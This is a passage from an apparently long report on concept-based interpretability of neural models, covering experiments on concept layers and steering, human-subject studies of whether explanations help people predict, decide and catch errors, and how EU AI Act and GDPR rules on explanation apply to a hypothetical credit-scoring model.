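Critics of the whole approach can object that a layer trained to match concept labels may look right to readers without determining the model's output. Madsen and colleagues raise a similar complaint about language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The written reasons can be plausible even when they didn't produce the answer, because training doesn't require the answer to depend on them.

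The sum rules out one version of this problem, in which the contribution shown for "criminal trials" has no effect on the logit. The logit includes that contribution, so if the layer shows 2.1, then 2.1 points of the logit came through that concept.

But the sum is exact whatever the concepts mean, because the residual is defined as *h* minus the concept contributions. Anyone could pick a random direction in an ordinary language model, call it "criminal trials", find that it contributes 0.3 to "guilty", and put the other 4.7 in the residual. The equation would be correct and nearly useless. An exact sum therefore meets the agreement condition but isn't evidence about interpretation or coverage. The small residual is evidence about coverage, while the accuracy of the names requires separate evidence.

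The team tested how well concepts' names match their effects in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They compared two schedules for replacing predicted concepts with the labelled ones. One gradually phased out the replacement, and the other kept making it half the time. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's direction favoured. The rating reached about 3.7 with continued replacement but stalled near 2.6 when replacement was phased out. Performance on language tasks was the same under both schedules. A concept's name can therefore fit its effects much less well without any drop in accuracy that a developer could notice.

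This partly supports the objection and partly answers it. A model can evidently perform well without its directions matching their names, so training has to target the match directly. But in this case, more supervision of the readable layer brought the directions closer to their names. When the team later phased out the replacements in Steerling-8B itself, the rating stayed at about 3.8, a little below "mostly represent the concept with minor noise" on the judge's scale.

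The directions also have effects that their names don't suggest. When the experimenters subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that topic, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The name describes the words that the concept makes more likely but not the ones it makes less likely. Madsen and colleagues added a rule that blocks this side effect during suppression. Explanations of ordinary outputs still include these negative contributions, which a reader would have trouble understanding.

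Steering, or pushing the model towards a concept while it writes, tests whether the transformer below the concept layer treats the concept in the same way as the layer does. The experimenters added a concept's direction to the values in earlier layers, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. On 72 random concepts, the steered model, after its main training run, scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 and 1.59, so steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly but produced much worse text. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strong the push.

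Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such pushes in the model's training, which would make it a failure of validity. They then trained the model with these pushes, rewarding the concept layer for registering the added concept and the output for using words typical of that concept. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06, and in a smaller trial the added training didn't reduce performance on other tasks. The improvement is useful for control, but the added training weakens one piece of evidence about meaning. Previously, nothing in training directly linked a concept's direction to words that fit its name, so a good match between them was an independent sign that the name was right. The added training rewarded nearly the same match that the judge measures.

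## Do people understand and decide better when they see the concepts?

Developers can measure leakage and coverage without human participants, but they have to test interpretability on people. These experiments measure four outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they make better decisions with its help, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they trust it. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. Someone who knows that a model adds $350,000 to the price of an apartment for every bathroom can predict its output well but may still accept an absurd price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

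### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, on models that predict apartment prices. In the first, all 1,250 participants saw eight facts about each of a series of New York apartments. Some had help from a linear model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others from one that used all eight facts. Half the people with each model saw its weights, and the other half saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. On typical apartments the two models gave the same price after rounding, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented them.

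After practising on ten apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, by a clear margin. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind people who saw no weights. A repeat with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same pattern. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output when there were two to remember, but seems to have hindered them when there were eight.

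*It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, reports two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in education predicted whether a model would flag a student as likely to fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate predicted whether a model would value a house at $645,000 or more. Everyone saw one model of a type usually called interpretable (a linear formula or a decision tree) and one black box (a random forest, which combines many trees). Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a tool that divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. On average, people were not significantly better at predicting the interpretable models, and they rated those models as more confusing.

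People were also worst at naming the model's most important feature when they saw the decision tree. Besides the mistake already mentioned, choosing the feature at the top, they often chose one at the end of a branch. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula chose the same one. A feature lower down can matter more overall if the tree uses it on several branches. The instructions had explained which features mattered most.

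Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. Their experiment is weaker support for this than it looks, because even the groups given a black box saw how important each feature was to the model. Each person also answered only one prediction question per model, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Some participants misread the question about importance, naming the feature that mattered most for one student or house instead of for the model as a whole.

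### How many concepts can people use?

The features in these experiments were plain facts, such as the number of bathrooms. With a concept-based explanation of a photo, people also have to judge whether each concept is there. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well 125 people recruited online could do this. Each person saw ten photos of scenes and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" and "sofa", and marked which ones were present in each photo. As they did so, the page added up the concepts' weights for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts.

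| What people saw | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | none to recognise | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column. For the concept groups, the program calculated a total for each scene from the concepts people marked, and the scene with the highest total counted as their answer. The experimenters used only photos for which the true concepts led to the model's answer, so a person who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The third that people got wrong therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts. The column measures how well people recognised concepts more than whether they understood the model. Even so, the concepts gave them little advantage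 over example photos, which took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, based on the fall in recognition and on people's preferences. When participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. But prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and no participant attempted the task with more, so 32 is a sensible guide for designers rather than a measured threshold. Koh's bird model uses 112 concepts, far above this limit.

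The limit probably also depends on the reader. Sokol and Vogt cite the classic estimate that people can hold seven items in working memory, give or take two, but add that repeated exposure lets people combine items into larger chunks. An ornithologist who sees "white throat, striped chest, plain belly" as one familiar pattern may be able to use a longer list than a beginner.

### Same model, different explanation

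A short list of concepts can still mislead if it reflects the photos used to produce it more than the model. Many post-hoc methods need a *probe dataset*, a set of photos in which people have already labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two common probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

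Other methods had the same problem. One that names individual units in a network gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. It called one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, the two datasets gave almost perpendicular directions for the same concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 over 32 concepts, although each direction detected its concept well within its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this happens because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photos and 0.5% of the ADE20k photos. The researchers advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but few datasets have the necessary labels.

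They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to detect than "bathroom". So it is doubtful that the classifier recognised the room by first recognising the toilet. A reader would probably find the explanation convincing anyway, because a person might recognise a bathroom that way.

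### Making better decisions

In the apartment experiments, people estimated prices after seeing the model's estimates. On typical apartments, having any version of the model made people more accurate than those without one, but less accurate than the model alone. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow its estimates any more closely.

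*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports a larger test of decisions made with a concept bottleneck. One group of 363 people sorted ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Another 342 people sorted ten photos into Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows. The experimenters assigned people to one of four conditions:

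- no support;
- the model's label only;
- the label and six concepts, shown as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not;
- the same display, with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed.

For every participant with support, the model was right on eight items and wrong on two. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct, and the five most accurate people in each condition won a bonus.

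| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did better than people without support, and the three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, but the label-only group did not. However, the gaps of three and four points between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant, so the results don't show that the concepts made the difference. The concepts may have helped a little, but with about 85 people in each group, the experiment couldn't reliably detect such a small effect.

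In the sparrow study, the experimenters also excluded 209 of 551 participants, most of them for failing attention checks. About two-thirds of those failures were in the group without support. This probably left that group unusually careful, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. To even out the group sizes, they stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same results.

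### Catching the model's mistakes

A model that is right 80% of the time can raise people's average accuracy just because they copy it. For the birds that the model got right in the sparrow task, people were correct 74% of the time without support, 85% with the label, 90% with the concepts and 89% with editable concepts. The birds that the model got wrong are a better test of whether an explanation helps people think critically, and the results for those were mixed.

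When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group. Nor did the benefit appear with sparrows. The averages given for that task imply a figure for people who saw concepts but couldn't edit them. If *w* is their accuracy on birds the model got wrong, then

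0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × *w* = 82%,

so *w* is about 50%. The same calculation gives about 69% for people without support, while those with editable concepts scored 60%. None of the drops from the unsupported group was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they are large enough to be worrying. A list of concepts may make a wrong answer look well founded.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found clearer evidence that seeing a model's workings can make people worse at catching its errors. Their model overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't see them, and the same happened in the second experiment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model estimated the sale price more accurately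 than people who had one. Among those who had a model, seeing the weights made the estimates worse.

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen might distract people from the odd combination of rooms. They also suspected that people who had just guessed the model's price accurately might have stayed close to that figure. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer did harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and the harm returned, so guessing can't have been the only cause. But when the screen showed a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of rooms, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

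So the problem is at least partly one of attention, and a better display can reduce it. The same weights helped the researchers see that the model overvalued bathrooms and design apartments to exploit this, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Seeing a model's workings may therefore help a developer find its weaknesses, even if it distracts someone pricing one apartment after another.

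### People who edit the concepts

Editing lets people change concepts they disagree with. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, people who could edit made an average of 6.9 changes over ten emails and 9.6 over ten birds. They were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. With sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%.

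Better concepts led to better answers only with the birds. People were right 88% of the time about birds for which they changed a concept, and 79% of the time about the rest. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. One likely reason for the difference is that the email concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. The researchers conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. This is plausible, but the bird task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts, so comparing these two tasks can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of easily identified concepts.

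About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Excluding them, accuracy in the editable sparrow group was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (*p* = 0.049). The gain was largest on birds the model got wrong, where accuracy was 65% compared with 60%.

This is the strongest result in favour of concepts, but it no longer compares randomly assigned groups. People who click may also look more carefully at the bird, and the label-only group still includes its less engaged members. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that it can't fully explain the result because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement with emails. Their tables weaken that argument. When they excluded the non-editors, the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to the label-only group, rose from 1.39 to 1.89 with sparrows and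 from 1.15 to 1.41 with emails, though the email difference wasn't significant. An experiment that required a random half of the participants to review every concept would be a better test.

The display also showed people less about the model than it seemed to. The boxes were only blue or grey, while the model used the strength of each detection, and the instructions warned that the same boxes could lead to different labels. Some names had also changed. The model was trained with the label "brown crown", but participants saw "crested head", defined as a small tuft of raised feathers. A person who saw a tuft and clicked the box was changing a value that the model had learned from the colour of the crown. People could evidently still benefit from editing, so a better decision doesn't prove that they understood what the concept represented in the model.

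Earlier studies of similar questions were much smaller. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology (doctors, consultants and trainees) to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept bottleneck model that was correct on 70% of them. They also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Seven of the 12 experts edited concepts, as did 23 of the 52 players who were able to. Only 14 of the 93 edits for skin images and 29 of the 243 in Blackjack changed the model's answer.

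People agreed more with a concept model than with an ordinary network, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. With only 13 players in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate improvement. The expert study had no group without concepts, so it can't show what the concepts contributed. The sliders may also have confused players, who had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dealer had several cards, on a continuous scale.

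*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* describes a more positive result from Das and colleagues (2023), who used two game-like tasks. People played alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again, and the explanations improved their later play. Each condition had only 15 people, and they could not edit anything. Because the final test was unaided, it measured how well the explanations taught people the game rather than how much they helped with decisions at the time.

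Editing may also be more useful for repairing a model than for deciding single cases. Furby and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the relationships between concepts had changed since training. People chose which concepts the model should stop using, and these choices worked better than random ones and almost as well as retraining.

### Trusting the model

Trust is the hardest of the four outcomes to interpret, because more trust is better only when it is warranted. Researchers also measure it in different ways. Furby and colleagues counted how often a person and the model gave the same answer, and found that editing often increased trust, though the trust was sometimes misplaced. Agreement is an ambiguous measure because a skilled player and an accurate model will often choose the same move even if the player ignores the model's advice.

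Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure that allows for this, called *weight of advice*. It compares a person's estimates before and after seeing the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "Model" or "Human Expert" also made no significant difference.

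The experimenters in the email and sparrow studies gave people an eight-question trust scale, which showed no significant differences between the three kinds of support. When they left out the people who never edited, the groups differed on one question in both tasks. Editors agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with median ratings of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows on a seven-point scale. Perhaps the editors had seen more of the model's mistakes. People with editable concepts were also more confident in their own sparrow identifications than people without support (a median of 4 against 3, where 6 is the maximum), but there was no such difference with emails.

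Mistakes in the concepts may also lead people to reject a correct answer. For sparrows that the model had labelled correctly, the researchers counted how many of the six concepts it had got wrong. Each extra error lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by 28% among people who could only look at the concepts, but the odds did not fall among those who could edit them. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself, and no bird had more than two errors. If the effect is real, people who can't correct an error such as "striped chest" may take it as a reason to distrust the whole prediction, while those who can may find that the label stays the same.

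## Which of the two do laws and official standards ask for?

European law mostly requires interpretability, although it often uses the word "transparency" for it. Fewer of its rules require disclosure of a model's workings, and those mainly benefit regulators and other companies. The main texts are the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems much like products, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework that defines transparency and interpretability separately.

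| Text | Who receives what | Workings or understanding? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system get output they can interpret, and instructions | Understanding | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision get an explanation of its main elements | Understanding | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect yet |
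| AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators and other developers get documents about general-purpose models | Some disclosure of workings | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to an automated decision get "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Understanding of the workings actually used | May 2018 |
| NIST framework | Organisations get guidance | Both | Voluntary, published in 2023 |

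### The AI Act

*Article 13*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The system is transparent enough if the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, so transparency is only a means here. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The list of required contents doesn't mention parameters, and it includes the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system without that ability isn't automatically unlawful.

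The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, come closer to calling for a view of a system's workings. *Recital 72*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents transparency as a response to "opacity and complexity" and says deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Recital 27, as quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a guide to the Act, defines transparency partly as "appropriate traceability and explainability". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties by themselves.

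*Article 86* (on the Commission's site) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, such as assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to show how the system calculated its output. According to *Recital 171*, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation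 must let people challenge the decision effectively.

It isn't clear that anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. It didn't postpone Article 86, which therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended *Article 113*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed to December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by then unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the wording implies that a private bank that keeps its 2026 credit model unchanged would not have to explain its decisions to anyone under Article 86, even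 after 2027, but this is not settled law.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. It could still matter where a person makes the final decision, because Article 86, unlike the GDPR right, isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and training process. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since August 2025, and models released before then have until August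 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

This describes a model's workings more than it reveals them, since a regulator can learn how many parameters a model has without seeing any of them. Developers who publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use under an open-source licence don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption treats public access as a substitute for documentation, but a reader may learn very little from public parameters, as ARC's experience with its tiny networks showed.

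### The NIST definitions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines three terms, where most laws use one. *Transparency* is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. *Explainability* refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates, and *interpretability* refers to what its output means in the context of its purpose. NIST associates transparency with the question of what happened, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision.

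Seeing a model's parameters and steps of calculation would fall partly under what NIST calls transparency, because it involves access, and partly under what it calls explainability, because it involves mechanism. NIST's definition of interpretability is close to the one used here, but it concerns what an output means and doesn't require that a person be able to predict the output. The framework is voluntary, but its vocabulary lets people ask for one property without implying the others, which the word "transparent" in Article 13 doesn't.

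### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain concerns a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's finances as too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

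It had given CK little more than the score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found this insufficient. Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce the decision, so CK went to the city's administrative court. That court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal evidently showed the opposite.

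The Vienna court appointed an expert, who asked for something close to full transparency. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR required.

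In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The judges began with the GDPR's term "meaningful" information, which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and to "relevant" in the Romanian one. They treated these senses as complementary. They then turned to Article 12, which requires information to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". "Transparent" here describes the information, not the model. Finally, they reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them.

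A company therefore can't meet the duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This fits the apartment-price experiments, where seeing eight weights seemed to hinder people. The CJEU objected to complex formulas but didn't forbid companies to include a formula. It also ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining.

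The judges suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must also be faithful. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one CK had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

The CJEU requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

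This arrangement partly solves the problem that applicants can't check an explanation of a secret model themselves, because an authority that holds the formula could compare it with what the company told the applicant. But the judgment describes the authority's task as deciding how much to disclose, and doesn't establish any routine check that explanations are true.

### A bottleneck that refuses credit

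Suppose a bank in the EU uses a concept bottleneck model to decide on loans. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A neural encoder reads a year of an applicant's bank transactions and returns three concept values between 0 and 1, and a linear head adds them up:

score = 0.5 + 4 × steady income − 2 × heavy debt − 3 × missed payments.

The bank refuses anyone with a score below zero. One applicant gets 0.4 for "steady income", 0.3 for "heavy debt" and 0.8 for "missed payments", so the score is 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 − 2.4 = −0.9.

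If the program refuses the loan without real human involvement, the GDPR right applies. It can also apply when a bank buys its scores from an agency. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. These rules may change, because proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Dun & Bradstreet judgment didn't deal with a concept-based model, so applying it to this one is an inference.

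The concept layer supplies much of what the judges asked for. The bank can tell the applicant that "missed payments" counted most, and that it would have approved the loan if that value had been 0.5 or lower and the others unchanged. It could add that a "steady income" value of 0.625 would also have been enough. A formula with three named terms might count as intelligible in itself, since the court objected to complex formulas.

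The values are probably also personal data. The CJEU treated the credit profile that a company generates about someone as data the person can ask to see, and "missed payments: 0.8" likewise describes an identifiable person. If so, the applicant could request the values and perhaps demand correction of a wrong one. It is less certain how the right to correction applies to a number that is a model's estimate rather than a recorded fact.

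A helpful explanation also reveals part of the formula. The two thresholds show that "missed payments" would have to fall by 0.3 or "steady income" rise by 0.225, so a competitor can work out that income has 0.3/0.225, or 4/3, times the weight of missed payments. The bank might claim that this is a trade secret, and an authority or court would then have to decide. The bank could instead give faithful reasons padded to protect the model, as Zhong and colleagues propose, but the padding hides which condition mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the court's suggestion that people learn what would have changed the result.

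The explanation so far leaves out the encoder, so the applicant knows that the model inferred missed payments but not which transactions it inferred them from. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so the three concept values alone would probably not be enough. The bank could remove transactions one at a time and rerun the model. Suppose that without one returned rent payment, "missed payments" falls to 0.3 and the score rises to +0.6. The applicant can then explain that the landlord had closed the account. The test shows the applicant which transaction mattered without showing how the encoder works, and the ruling seems to require no more than that.

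Leakage is a more serious omission. Suppose two people have the same payment history, income and debts but live in different districts, and the encoder gives them 0.45 and 0.55 for "missed payments". With the other values as before, their scores are +0.15 and −0.15, so only the first gets the loan. The bank tells the second person that missed payments were the reason. If the district made the difference, that explanation doesn't describe the principles "actually applied" and probably breaches the GDPR. But the applicant can't discover this from one set of values or from the published weights, because the extra information enters through the encoder. Someone would have to compare many applicants or test the encoder directly.

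For the individual applicant, a named concept they can contest probably counts for more in EU law than published weights. The GDPR right exists so that people can challenge a decision, and a bank employee can investigate the claim "you say I missed payments, but I didn't". If the employee agrees and sets the concept's value to 0, the score becomes +1.5 and the model approves the loan. A list of weights gives the applicant nothing comparable to dispute. The weights determine whether a successful challenge would change the outcome, but the bank can convey that by stating the threshold.

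Regulators could use the model's workings differently, to look for the effect of the district. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks, which could include the encoder and the records of other applicants. Article 13 of the AI Act may eventually help the bank in a similar way if it bought the model from another company. If the developer knew that "missed payments" also reflected where people live, it would probably have to disclose this in the instructions as a known risk to fundamental rights.
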